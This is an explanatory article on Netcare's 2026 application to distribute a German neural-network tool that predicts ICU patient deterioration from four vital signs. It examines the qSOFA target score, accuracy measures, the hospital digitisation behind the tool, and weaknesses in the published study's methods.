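# Netcare's application to license an AI algorithm that predicts patient deterioration in South Africa

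## What Netcare applied for in August 2026

Netcare, a South African private hospital group, announced in August 2026 that it was applying to become the local distributor of medical software developed by a German company, Telehealth Competence Center (TCC). The software uses four vital signs from a patient's bedside monitor to estimate the chance that the patient will seriously deteriorate in the next several hours. The application goes to the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, because South African rules count software that forecasts a patient's decline as a medical device. Netcare's intensive care doctors had had the software since May 2025 as part of a clinical study.

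### The announcement

Most of what the public knows comes from Netcare's *Partnership with German AI health developer expands* (2026), a press release dated 7 August. TechCentral's *Netcare bets on AI to catch deterioration doctors cannot see* (2026) had already appeared on 5 August, and ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* (2026) on 6 August. ITWeb quotes only the three people quoted in the release, in the same words.

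Netcare says in the opening sentence of its release that the algorithm is on its way to SAHPRA for "licensing approval", but later says it is applying to become the technology's South African distributor, "for wider use in its hospitals". The second description is probably more accurate, because SAHPRA licenses companies and, as of September 2025, had not begun to register individual medical devices. Netcare does not specify which wards "wider use" would include.

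Netcare cites a clinical study in its intensive care and high care units as grounds for the application. (A high care unit watches patients more closely than a general ward and less closely than intensive care.) The announcement calls the study successful but gives no patient or alarm counts, no death rates, and no comparison with patients whose doctors lacked the tool. ITWeb went further, writing that the study had demonstrated the tool's ability to identify early warning signs. That may well be true, but readers have nothing to check it against. The announcement also omits the submission date and the product's name.

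TCC and Netcare are also working on models to predict kidney failure, breathing trouble severe enough to need a ventilator, and patients' return to critical care after leaving it. It is unclear how far along these are. Medical Brief's *Netcare picks up pace on AI implementation*, a summary of a News24 report on Netcare's results for the six months to March 2026, says that Netcare had already applied for three further models, including one for kidney failure. But in August Reitze Rodseth, Netcare's head of clinical data innovation and research, said the partners were only now turning to kidney failure. Nothing in the August release suggests that the new application covers anything beyond the deterioration algorithm.

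### Who does what

Five organisations matter to the story.

- Netcare is the applicant and would be the distributor. Tech.eu's *TCC transforms ICU healthcare delivery with €20M raise* (2024) put its size at 44 hospitals and 9,000 beds, about 1,000 of them in intensive care.
- TCC is the developer, and its affiliate TCC Clinical Solutions GmbH appears in the release as the manufacturer. According to Fraunhofer IGD (2023), a German research institute that entered a partnership with TCC, Christian Storm and David Barg founded the company in 2020. It is based in Hamburg and advises intensive care units remotely.
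- SAHPRA decides on the application.
- The University of KwaZulu-Natal, in Durban, supplied some of the researchers who tested the algorithm.
- DigitalOn Tech, a South African software company, also took part in the testing. Its Digital-On Tech's *Support Ticketing Portal* page shows that it supports CareOn, the electronic medical record system in which Netcare stores readings from bedside monitors.

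*Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* (Thiele, Rodseth and colleagues, 2025) is the algorithm's published description. Storm, TCC's chief executive, and Richard Friedland, Netcare's chief executive, are among the co-authors. The manufacturer and the would-be distributor therefore produced the main published evidence between them. Developers and hospitals commonly write up their own work, since someone with access to the patients has to do it.

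Accounts of who developed the algorithm have also changed. According to the August 2026 release, TCC's scientists developed it and the other organisations helped to test it. Netcare's *Ten hours into the future* (2025) credited the development to researchers from seven institutions, including Netcare, the Charité hospital in Berlin and two American medical schools. Medical Brief, reporting Friedland's remarks to investors, calls it Netcare's "own algorithm".

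DigitalOn Tech's website complicates this further. Digital-On Tech's *Soteria Sepsis Prediction Platform* describes a product that takes in the same four vital signs, predicts the same outcome over the same 8 to 10 hours, and feeds its results into CareOn. The page assigns all intellectual property in Soteria to an American company, CareExcel Inc., and contains no mention of TCC. A companion page, Digital-On Tech's *eMedys AG*, places CareExcel in a German-based group of companies under Stephan Fabian Berger. (A Fabian Berger is also among the authors of the 2025 paper, though no public document confirms that this is the same man.)

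Soteria is presumably the software that has been running the published model in Netcare's hospitals. If so, TCC's product might be the same code under another name or a separate build of the same idea. The public documents do not settle either question. On TCC Clinical Solutions' website, *TCC Core* lists an "Early Deterioration Service" among planned tools. That seems to fit, but Netcare has not linked its application to that name. The distinction matters because evidence from a study supports the version of the software that ran in the study, and a distributor brings in one particular manufacturer's product.

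### What the software does, and what it leaves to the doctor

Clinical decision support is software that shows a clinician information about a particular patient, and the clinician then decides what to do. A familiar example is the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. The doctor can change the prescription, or keep it because of information the program lacks.

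TCC's algorithm uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, which is the share of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Bedside monitors in intensive care record all four automatically. An artificial neural network, which passes the readings through layers of units with weights learned from past data, estimates the patient's risk of deterioration.

Soteria expresses that risk as a percentage, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and colours it green below 40% and red at 75% or above. According to Digital-On Tech's *CareOn qSOFA HL7 Integration Platform*, the percentage then appears in CareOn on the observation chart, beside the vital signs, and in a banner on the patient's record.

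There the software's part ends. A doctor who sees a high number might examine the patient, send blood to the laboratory, start antibiotics, or look at the chart and conclude that the patient is fine. The number carries no diagnosis. Thiele and colleagues built the model to flag deterioration from any cause, be it failing lungs, a failing heart or an infection, and they warn against using it to work out which. So "sepsis algorithm", the name that turns up in several press accounts and on DigitalOn Tech's own pages, is too narrow. (Sepsis is the body's runaway reaction to an infection, and it is one cause of deterioration among several.)

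Netcare's description of the algorithm as predicting risk "before it becomes otherwise detectable" and TechCentral's headline about deterioration that doctors cannot see also need some caution. Thiele and colleagues compared their neural network with four other statistical models, but not with doctors. An experienced intensive care nurse who sees a rising heart rate and falling blood pressure may already be worried, and the paper doesn't show how often the software would detect the risk before she did.

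### The score behind the prediction

"Deterioration" sounds like a matter of judgement, and a model needs something it can count. Thiele and colleagues used a bedside score called qSOFA, short for quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It runs from 0 to 3, with one point for each of these:

- a breathing rate of 22 or more breaths a minute;
- a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 100 or less, in millimetres of mercury;
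- an altered mental state, which means a score below 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale.

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, from 3 for no response to 15 for fully alert. The cut-offs are standard, and Innolitics lists the same limits for breathing and blood pressure in its summary of an American filing for a different qSOFA program. In the published model, a patient counts as having deteriorated once the qSOFA score reaches 2.

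Take an invented patient, a man of 67 two days after bowel surgery.

| Reading | 08:00 | Points | 18:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 20 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 106 | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| qSOFA | | 0 | | 2 |

At 18:00 he counts as having deteriorated, even though he is awake and talking. At 08:00 his qSOFA score is 0, the same as a healthy person's, though he is breathing slightly fast and his blood pressure is not far above the cutoff. The algorithm is meant to raise the alarm at around 08:00. It can use information that qSOFA doesn't, including how close each reading is to its cutoff, his heart rate and his oxygen saturation.

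Two of the three parts of qSOFA, breathing rate and systolic pressure, are also inputs to the algorithm. The third, the coma scale, is not, because a person has to assess it at the bedside. The software therefore largely forecasts later values of readings it already takes, which is an easier and narrower task than "predicting life-threatening deterioration" might suggest. A patient can reach a qSOFA of 2 and recover within the hour, or become gravely ill from something that changes none of the three parts until late.

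### How to read a claim about accuracy

In November 2024 Tech.eu reported that a TCC algorithm "for predicting sepsis with 80 per cent probability" was close to approval as a medical product. It is not clear what the 80 per cent measures, and the several possible meanings have very different consequences for the nurse who answers the alarms.

In a hypothetical ward of ten patients, a program scores each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100 at 08:00. By 18:00, the patients who scored 80 and 35 have deteriorated. The other eight, who scored 60, 45, 30, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5, have stayed stable. An alarm set to go off at 40 or above would have sounded for three patients, the one at 80, who deteriorated, and the ones at 60 and 45, who did not.

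Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the program flags. Here it flagged one of two, or 50%. Specificity is the share of stable patients whom it does not flag, which here was six of eight, or 75%. Calculating either one means first sorting patients by whether they deteriorated, then checking which ones the program flagged.

A nurse who receives an alarm wants to know whether the patient will deteriorate. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are followed by deterioration, which here is one in three. Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alarm who stay stable, which here is six in seven, or 86%.

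All four numbers depend on the alarm threshold the hospital chooses. If the threshold is 25 instead of 40, the program catches both deteriorating patients and sensitivity rises to 100%. But it also flags three of the eight stable patients, so specificity drops to about 63%. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a deteriorating patient compared with making an unnecessary trip to the bedside.

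The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well the program ranks patients by risk, wherever the line is drawn. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one deteriorating patient and one stable patient, in which the deteriorating patient had the higher score. This ward has 16 such pairs. The deteriorating patient who scored 80 outranks all eight stable patients and the one who scored 35 outranks six, so the AUC is 14/16, or about 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC is a good way to compare two models on the same patients, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a shift will bring.

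If the number of stable patients doubles to 16, with the same spread of scores, and the alarm is set back to 40, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same. But the ward now gets four false alarms for its one true alarm, so the positive predictive value falls from one in three to one in five. It falls because deterioration is rarer among the monitored patients, not because the program is worse. The same would happen if a hospital moved a tool from intensive care to wards where fewer patients deteriorate.

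### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 5 February 2023: researchers extract the Netcare patient records, covering 2019 to 2022, on which Thiele and colleagues built the model. Netcare and TCC date their partnership to the same year.
- 4 November 2024: Tech.eu reports that TCC has raised €20 million, mainly to develop algorithms that predict deterioration.
- 8 January 2025: Thiele and colleagues publish the model in the *Journal of Clinical Medicine*.
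- 28 May 2025: the algorithm goes live in all Netcare intensive care units as part of a study with ethics approval. Netcare announces that it has built the tool into CareOn "with approval from" SAHPRA.
- 26 September 2025: the regulator issues guidance on medical AI, SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).
- First half of 2026: after the half-year to the end of March, Friedland tells investors that Netcare is already using the algorithm to detect sepsis hours before symptoms appear, as Medical Brief reports.
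- 5 to 7 August 2026: news of the application to SAHPRA appears, first in the press and then on Netcare's website.
- Early December 2026: four months on, no news of a decision by SAHPRA has appeared.

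## From bedside scores to continuous monitoring, 2016 to 2023

### Why hospitals score vital signs

Badly abnormal vital signs tend to precede cardiac arrest and death, which Kachingwe (2022) cites as a reason for studying them in Malawian intensive care patients. But a nurse can't conclude much from one abnormal reading. A breathing rate of 23 might be caused by a failing lung, pain, or a recent walk to the bathroom. A score adds several readings together and attaches a rule to the total, such as "call a doctor at 5". This gives the nurse a reason to wake someone beyond a feeling that the patient looks wrong.

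The score behind Netcare's algorithm, qSOFA, came out of a disagreement over how to define sepsis. No laboratory test can establish for certain whether a patient has it, so doctors have to agree on a definition. From 1991 they used infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation: abnormal temperature, fast heart rate, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. Doctors call these the SIRS criteria, for systemic inflammatory response syndrome.

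In January 2014, the European and American intensive care societies convened 19 specialists to revisit the definition of sepsis. Their conclusions appeared in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). They unanimously judged the SIRS rule unhelpful. Many hospital patients meet it without ever having an infection. It also misses some who are very ill. Among patients admitted to critical care in Australia and New Zealand with an infection and a newly failing organ, one in eight had fewer than two of the four signs.

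Under the new definition, sepsis was life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a disordered response to infection. Doctors were to measure the dysfunction with an existing score, SOFA, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. An infected patient whose score rises by 2 points has roughly a 10% chance of dying in hospital. But SOFA requires measurements of blood oxygen, platelets, creatinine and bilirubin, which ambulance crews and ward nurses seldom have to hand, so the specialists wanted a short version for them.

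Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, built the qSOFA score from the records of 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They counted infection as suspected when staff had both taken a culture and given antibiotics, which left 148,907 of 1.3 million hospital visits and stays. They split these at random into two halves and used the first to find, for each measurement, the cut-off that best separated patients who died from those who lived. Then they added measurements one at a time, keeping only the three that improved the prediction enough to justify a longer score. The three had different weights in the statistical model, but the researchers gave each one point, "favoring simplicity over accuracy". In the second half, patients with 2 points or more died 3 to 14 times as often as patients with fewer points and a similar starting risk.

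Singer and colleagues recommended qSOFA for adults with suspected infection in ambulances, emergency departments and general wards. Netcare's algorithm forecasts qSOFA in intensive care, for patients with and without infections. A threshold can be useful to forecast even where it makes a poor screening test, but the evidence for qSOFA is weaker outside the settings it was meant for.

### How well qSOFA predicts death

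The table gives the AUC of qSOFA for predicting death among patients with suspected infections. The deaths were in hospital for the American patients and in intensive care for the South African ones.

| Patients | qSOFA | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, outside intensive care | 0.81 | SOFA, 0.79 |
| Pennsylvania, in intensive care | 0.66 | SOFA, 0.74 |
| Chicago, wards and emergency department | 0.69 | National Early Warning Score, 0.77 |
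| KwaZulu-Natal, medical patients in intensive care | 0.60 | age, sex and HIV status, 0.59 |
| KwaZulu-Natal, surgical patients in intensive care | 0.60 | age, sex and HIV status, 0.64 |

In Pennsylvania, the short score performed slightly better than the long one on the wards but much worse in intensive care, probably because its three readings partly reflect the treatment patients receive there. A ventilator can set the breathing rate, sedatives lower the coma score, and drugs keep blood pressure up.

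The South African figures come from Edendale Hospital in Pietermaritzburg, a 900-bed public hospital with a nine-bed intensive care unit. In *qSOFA as a predictor of ICU outcomes in a resource-limited setting*, Savarimuthu, Cairns and colleagues looked back at adults admitted to that unit between 2014 and 2018. Among patients with infections, a score of 2 made no detectable difference to the odds of dying in the unit, while a score of 3 nearly tripled them. The score predicted death better among patients without infections, for whom a 2 roughly tripled the odds and a 3 multiplied them by about six. That is mildly encouraging for Netcare, whose algorithm is supposed to catch deterioration from any cause, but the score's overall ability to tell survivors from non-survivors was still only fair to poor.

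The second Edendale cohort, shown in the table's last two rows, had 1,162 patients with suspected infections (287 medical, 875 surgical). This time the researchers used the score from when the patient was referred to intensive care, before treatment there could affect it. A score of 3 was again associated with more than double the odds of death in both medical and surgical patients, and a score of 2 again showed no clear effect. But qSOFA ranked patients by risk no better than age, sex and HIV status did. Adding it to those three raised the AUC slightly, to 0.64 for medical patients and 0.69 for surgical patients.

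Part of the trouble is that 71% of the medical patients and 62% of the surgical ones already scored 2 or more at referral, so that threshold couldn't separate them very well. The two cohorts also come from the same unit in the same years, which makes them closer to one body of evidence than to two independent tests. Edendale's patients averaged about 41 years old, and many of the surgical cases had injuries, so Netcare's private patients may well differ. *Prognostic evaluation of quick sequential organ failure assessment score in ICU patients* covers more countries and similarly finds qSOFA generally limited as a predictor of death in intensive care patients with sepsis.

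Outside intensive care, better scores than qSOFA already existed. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which hospitals across the United Kingdom use, covers breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, as qSOFA does, and adds pulse, temperature, oxygen saturation and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. It also gives more points the further a reading is from normal. At 08:00, the invented patient two days after bowel surgery has a systolic pressure of 106, which earns one NEWS point but no qSOFA points. By 18:00, his breathing rate and blood pressure together would earn five NEWS points.

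*Quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment, Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome, and Early Warning* (Churpek, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) compared qSOFA with NEWS in 30,677 patients at the University of Chicago's hospital. The patients had suspected infections on a ward or in the emergency department between 2008 and 2016. The researchers took each patient's highest score before any move to intensive care and checked who later died or needed intensive care. A qSOFA of 2 or more identified 54% of those patients, with a specificity of 67%. A NEWS of 8 or more identified 67% of them at nearly the same specificity.

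NEWS also gave more notice. Most of the patients who died or went to intensive care had reached a NEWS of 7 by 12 hours beforehand, against 5 hours for a qSOFA of 2. Almost half had still not reached a qSOFA of 2 when the event came. This bears directly on an algorithm that has a qSOFA of 2 as its target, because even a perfect forecast of that target would have given no alarm for those patients. (They were ward and emergency patients, and the proportion in intensive care could be quite different.)

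The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend NEWS, its update NEWS2, a related score called MEWS, or the older SIRS criteria over qSOFA as a single tool to screen hospital patients for sepsis. The panel rated the evidence as moderate. The guidelines appeared online on 23 March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Guidelines released for management of sepsis in adults, children* (2026), about four months before Netcare announced its application. The 2021 edition had already advised against using qSOFA alone, according to *Comparison of selected recommendation statements* (2026).

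The reason is that qSOFA misses too many patients, as NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* explains. It is a little odd that SIRS is back on the approved list after the 2016 specialists rejected it, but SIRS misses few patients, and some false alarms are acceptable in a screening test if a clinician checks each one.

### What a continuous model could fix

Staff take bedside scores at intervals, and a patient can get much worse between rounds. Friedland, Netcare's chief executive, has cited this gap in arguing for wearable monitors on general wards. Medical Brief reports that he said nurses there check vital signs four to six times a day for about ten minutes, which leaves patients unmonitored 96% of the time.

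*The sensitivity of qSOFA calculated at triage and during emergency department treatment* analysed 2,859 sepsis cases and showed how much a single check can miss. A qSOFA of 2 on arrival identified 33% of the patients who later died in hospital, while the highest score at any point in emergency treatment identified 69%. Some of that gain is automatic, because repeated measurement gives every patient more chances to reach the threshold, including those who will recover.

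Scoring patients more often may not by itself improve accuracy much. *Prognostic value of serial score measurements of the national early warning score* (Zonneveld, van Wijk and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,750 patients with possible sepsis in a Dutch emergency department, where research staff measured vital signs every half hour. The outcome to be predicted was organ failure, intensive care or death within 72 hours. The AUC of NEWS rose from 0.62 on arrival to 0.65 an hour later, and qSOFA showed no significant change. Patients whose scores fell sharply deteriorated more often than patients whose scores rose sharply, presumably because a score has to be high before it can fall far. A model that uses continuous data therefore has to do more with the trend than subtract one score from another.

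In intensive care, monitors already track patients continuously, but staff still have to calculate the score, and people make mistakes when they add up early warning scores by hand. The second weakness of qSOFA is that someone has to assess the patient's mental state, which a busy clinician may not get round to.

Researchers usually treat missing readings as normal. Seymour and colleagues did so on the reasoning that a clinician at the bedside would do the same. This method counts patients as alert when no one has assessed their alertness.

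A model that runs on four automatic readings avoids the problem by leaving out mental state, but it loses a useful sign. Of the 11,729 patients in the Chicago data who reached a qSOFA of 2, 57% had an altered mental state as one of the signs that first brought them to that score. The model has to predict such cases from its four readings alone. This is sometimes possible, because a patient who is becoming confused is often also breathing faster, but it is much harder when alertness declines first and the readings stay steady.

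### How Netcare connected its hospitals

None of this is possible in a hospital where nurses copy readings onto paper. Netcare began to digitise in 2017, and in 2018 it earmarked R600 million for the work, according to Daily Maverick's *Netcare digitisation programme makes it the single-largest buyer of iPads* (2024). Friedland called it the riskiest project the group had undertaken. He said people commonly believed at the time that IT projects cost three times their budget, took twice as long as planned and delivered a fraction of the benefits.

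CareOn combines products from several companies. Deutsche Telekom supplied the electronic record, iMedOne. Apple supplied more than 12,000 tablets, and IBM supplied a database that checks prescriptions for wrong doses and interactions. The most important part for the algorithm is Capsule Technologies' software, which takes readings from bedside equipment and passes them into the patient's record. Capsule entered the South African market through Telekom and sold its software alongside iMedOne. Deutsche Telekom presented the software to its own readers as a way to spare intensive care staff from transferring data by hand.

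Friedland worried more about whether nurses would use the machines than about the machines themselves, since many nurses had rarely used a computer. Netcare had them start by playing the game Candy Crush. A 54-year-old nursing sister at Milpark Hospital in Johannesburg, the pilot site, proudly told him that she had just been given her first computer.

The rollout took longer than planned, though it seems to have stayed within its budget:

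- The original plan, in ITIJ's *New hospital digitisation programme*, was a pilot at Milpark from March 2019, a wider rollout from 2020 and completion in 2022.
- By May 2023 CareOn was running in 30 acute hospitals with 6,722 beds, or 70% of the group's registered beds, as Daily Maverick (2023) reported. Netcare had spent R43 million on it in the latest reporting period and put savings for the half-year at R50 million.
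- In July 2023 Netcare (2023) told shareholders that costs were below budget and that it expected to finish in April 2024.
- The first phase did end in 2024, six years after it began, by the reckoning of Daily Investor's *South Africa's largest private hospital group being rebuilt from scratch*. Gross savings later reached R705 million.

Those savings came from the whole record system, including electronic prescriptions and reduced printing, so they are not evidence about the algorithm. Netcare described the connection of equipment in intensive care units and operating theatres as "well established" in all its hospitals by May 2025, but did not say how many monitors were connected. Thiele and colleagues built their model on records from 2019 to 2022, when Netcare was still rolling out CareOn.

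### TCC and the ten-hour claim

TCC worked in remote medicine before it moved into prediction. A small hospital may have intensive care beds but no intensive care specialist at night, and TCC sells such hospitals specialist advice by video. Fraunhofer IGD reported that by July 2023, specialists in TCC's Hamburg and Berlin centres were advising 13 hospitals around the clock. TCC's *Who's doing the work?* credits Storm, its chief executive, with 15 years in intensive care at the Charité hospital in Berlin and two years of machine learning research at Johns Hopkins University.

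According to T Cloud Public's *Telemedicine and intensive care from the cloud*, TCC's platform collects data from bedside devices and hospital record systems and shows it to the remote doctor during the consultation. Such a company would want an algorithm because a doctor in Hamburg responsible for patients in a dozen towns can't walk past their beds and needs some way to decide whom to look at first.

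Telekom, whose cloud TCC used, became TCC's partner in selling a sepsis algorithm. On 5 April 2023, Telekom's IT arm, T-Systems, announced in *Preventing blood poisoning with artificial intelligence* that the two companies were piloting the algorithm in two hospitals and considered it ready for the market. The hospital sends vital signs to Telekom's cloud, where the algorithm estimates each patient's risk, and a dashboard displays the result. According to the announcement, the warning comes around ten hours before sepsis begins. Storm added that the algorithm "is constantly learning", which could mean that it kept changing after installation, or only that TCC kept improving it between versions. A hospital would want to know which, because pilot results are weaker evidence about software that has changed since the pilot.

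The partners then demonstrated the algorithm live at DMEA, a digital health trade fair in Berlin, probably in April 2023, though TCC's account is undated. According to TCC, the dashboard warns staff up to ten hours before the onset of sepsis, about seven hours sooner than earlier methods, and determines both whether and when sepsis will occur. The company cited no study for these claims and did not name the earlier methods.

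Ten hours of warning would be very useful if the warnings are usually right, but a long warning is easy to get if false alarms are ignored. In Chicago, most of the patients who died or went to intensive care had reached a qSOFA of 1 at least 17 hours beforehand. But 87% of the patients who did neither also reached a qSOFA of 1, so an alarm set at that score would have gone off for nearly everybody. The 17 hours are also not directly comparable with TCC's ten, because they count back from death or transfer and TCC's count back from the start of sepsis. A claim about hours of warning needs a false alarm rate beside it, and TCC gave none at DMEA.

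Netcare and TCC also date their partnership to 2023. Telekom was doing business with both by then and may have introduced them, though that is a guess. Researchers extracted the Netcare records on 5 February, only two months before Telekom said the German algorithm was ready for the market. That would have been little time to develop a new medical product, so TCC probably trained the version it showed in Berlin on other patients.

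## How the algorithm was built on Netcare's records, 2023 to January 2025

After the extraction in February 2023, staff from Netcare, TCC and the Charité cleaned and analysed the 2019 to 2022 records together, using an anonymised copy of the database. The Charité's ethics committee had approved the project in August 2022 and waived the requirement for patients' consent because the data already existed.

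Thiele and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2024, about three months before publication. They had no funding beyond their salaries. All declared that they had no conflict of interest, although some work for Netcare or TCC, which a broader definition would count as a conflict.

### 173 patients out of 7,156

The study included adults in intensive care whose qSOFA was below 2 at the start. Each needed at least 24 hours of recordings of seven vital signs and complete records of the three parts of qSOFA, including the coma scale. Thiele and colleagues screened 7,156 patients, and 173 of them (2.4%) qualified. Of those, 76 later reached a qSOFA of 2 or more and 97 did not.

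Some of this loss is probably harmless, because a hospital that had not yet connected its monitors would drop out whatever its patients were like. Thiele and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the gaps are "at least missing at random". In statistics, this means the gaps may depend on recorded data, such as age, but not on the missing values themselves.

The patients included may not be representative, for two reasons. Nurses may fill in the coma scale more thoroughly for patients who worry them, which would make the patients with complete records sicker than the rest. The algorithm also used readings from the 24 hours before deterioration, so anyone who deteriorated on their first day was left out. That could be a large group. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 sepsis models and described one dataset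 that shrank drastically once researchers removed patients whose sepsis began within seven hours of admission.

Thiele and colleagues don't compare the 173 with the other 6,983, although that would have helped. They compare only the patients who deteriorated with those who stayed stable, and the two groups look much alike. The average ages were 64 and 62, women made up 42% and 45%, and 53% and 47% had a circulatory or respiratory diagnosis. The paper has no figures on ventilators, sedation, blood pressure drugs or which hospitals the patients were in.

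The 173 patients supplied 28,348 "longitudinal measurements", or about 164 each. Thiele and colleagues don't define the term. If a measurement is a full set of vital signs taken at one moment, each patient had a set taken every nine minutes. If it is a single reading of one of the seven signs, each sign was read only about once an hour, which is hardly frequent enough for a paper meant to use high-frequency data.

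They then split the patients at random, 100 for training the models and 73 for testing them. The published test percentages only fit if 34 of the 73 test patients deteriorated, which leaves 42 in the training group. Thiele and colleagues say their sample was large enough by the guidelines of Frank Harrell, a statistician who wrote a standard textbook on regression. A common rule of thumb in that tradition is to have 10 to 20 events, in this case patients who deteriorated, per candidate variable. The training group had 42 events for seven candidate variables, or six per variable. Counting only the four variables they kept gives about ten, but the rule applies to all the variables researchers tried, because trying more variables makes it more likely that one will appear predictive by chance.

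### From raw readings to four numbers

Monitor data contain a lot of noise. Heart rate readings can jump for a minute when a patient coughs, an electrode slips or a nurse rolls the patient over. Thiele and colleagues used a median filter to remove such spikes, replacing each reading with the middle value of all the readings in a sliding two-hour window.

The table applies this to an invented patient whose heart rate is recorded every half hour, so a two-hour window includes five readings, counting those at both ends.

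| Time | Heart rate | Median of the window | Average of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 88 | | |
| 06:30 | 90 | | |
| 07:00 | 142 | | |
| 07:30 | 91 | | |
| 08:00 | 93 | 91 | 101 |
| 08:30 | 95 | 93 | 102 |
| 09:00 | 96 | 95 | 103 |

At 08:00 the window holds 88, 90, 142, 91 and 93. Sorted, these are 88, 90, 91, 93 and 142, so the median is 91. The false reading of 142 raises the average by about ten beats but does not change the median, which still shows the slow, real rise from 91 to 95.

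The filter also erases a real burst of fast heartbeat that lasts ten minutes, and a sudden lasting change doesn't show fully until it fills more than half the window, which takes about an hour. Thiele and colleagues don't specify whether their window excluded later readings, as the one in the table does. A live system has to exclude them because they don't exist yet.

Next they put the vital signs on a common scale with a z-transformation:

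z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the smoothed reading, m is the average of that vital sign across patients, and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between patients. If the average heart rate is 90 with a standard deviation of 15, a rate of 105 becomes +1. Without this step, a blood pressure of 120 would count for more than a breathing rate of 20 because the number is bigger.

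The seven candidates were systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, heart rate and temperature. Thiele and colleagues kept systolic pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and heart rate, because only these had a "relevant impact" on performance. They don't explain how large an impact had to be to count as relevant. Dropping two of the three blood pressures makes sense, since the three overlap heavily. Dropping temperature is more surprising, because the press often calls the tool a sepsis algorithm, though many intensive care patients run a fever for other reasons.

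### Why so few inputs

The case for a short list of predictors rests on the idea that a useful predictor should be recent and should change when the patient's condition changes. Thiele and colleagues give the example of predicting death from a heart attack. A raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is a stronger clue than a history of heart disease, because the history does not change with the patient's current condition.

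By this standard, much of the data used in intensive care scores is out of date. Laboratories run many tests once a day, and staff may assess a patient only once or twice a day. The model uses four vital signs that are recorded automatically, which avoids that delay and creates no extra work for nurses. It could in principle also run outside intensive care, wherever a hospital records vital signs electronically.

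Leaving out blood tests could make the algorithm less accurate, because they contain information that vital signs don't. A rising creatinine, for example, is a sign of failing kidneys and may appear while all four vital signs are still normal. It is hard to tell from other people's models whether leaving such tests out reduces accuracy much. In the review by Moor and colleagues, the number of inputs ranged from 2 to 119. The model with 119 inputs and one with four vital signs both had an AUC of 0.88, but the first predicted sepsis for the next day and the second four hours ahead. Moor and colleagues consider numerical comparison across such studies nearly impossible. Thiele and colleagues could have tested the effect directly by adding laboratory results to the Netcare data and seeing whether the AUC rose, but they didn't.

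### The network

Thiele and colleagues built the network with neuralnet, a free package for the statistical language R. Günther and Fritsch (2010), in *neuralnet*, give the general formula for a network with one hidden layer, which is the kind used here:

o(x) = f( w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ · f( w₀ⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · xᵢ ) )

f(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

- xᵢ is one of the standardised vital signs, with i running from 1 to 4.
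- j numbers the hidden units, from 1 up to however many the network has.
- wᵢⱼ is the weight that hidden unit j gives to vital sign i, and w₀ⱼ is a constant added to that unit's total.
- wⱼ is the weight on the result of hidden unit j, and w₀ is a constant added at the end.
- Σ means "add up", over the vital signs inside the inner bracket and over the hidden units outside it.
- f is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 (e is about 2.718).
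- o(x) is the output, and a higher output means a higher risk.

This example uses a single hidden unit and invented weights. A patient's heart rate is one standard deviation above average (+1), systolic pressure is one below (−1), breathing rate is half a standard deviation above (+0.5) and oxygen saturation is half below (−0.5). The weights, in the same order, are 0.6, −0.8, 1.0 and −0.4, and the constant is 0. The inner total is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.1, which f turns into 0.89. If the output weight is 4 and the last constant is −3, the outer total is 4 × 0.89 − 3 = 0.56, which f turns into 0.64. A patient who is average on all four signs would get 0.27.

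In the last step, the published model predicts deterioration if the network's output is above a cut-off of 0.335, so the first patient sets off an alarm and the average one doesn't. Thiele and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.335, but they list it beside Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), and researchers often choose the cut-off that maximises J. Soteria, the software that presumably runs the model in Netcare's hospitals, stays green up to 40%. If Soteria's percentage is the network's output, it would show green for a patient at 36%, who is above the paper's cut-off.

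Training finds the weights, which start as random numbers. The program computes the output for each training patient, compares it with what happened (1 for deterioration, 0 for none), and adds up the squared differences. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this total error, and adjusts the weight to lower it.

Thiele and colleagues used a version called resilient backpropagation, which uses only the direction in which each weight should change and gives each weight its own step size. The step grows while the direction stays the same. When the direction flips, the last move has overshot the lowest point, so the program undoes it and takes a smaller step. Training stops when changing any weight would make almost no difference to the error, or after 100,000 rounds.

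This procedure can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest, so a different random start can give a different network. With only 100 training patients, the difference could be noticeable. Thiele and colleagues don't report how many starts they tried, and the package's default is one.

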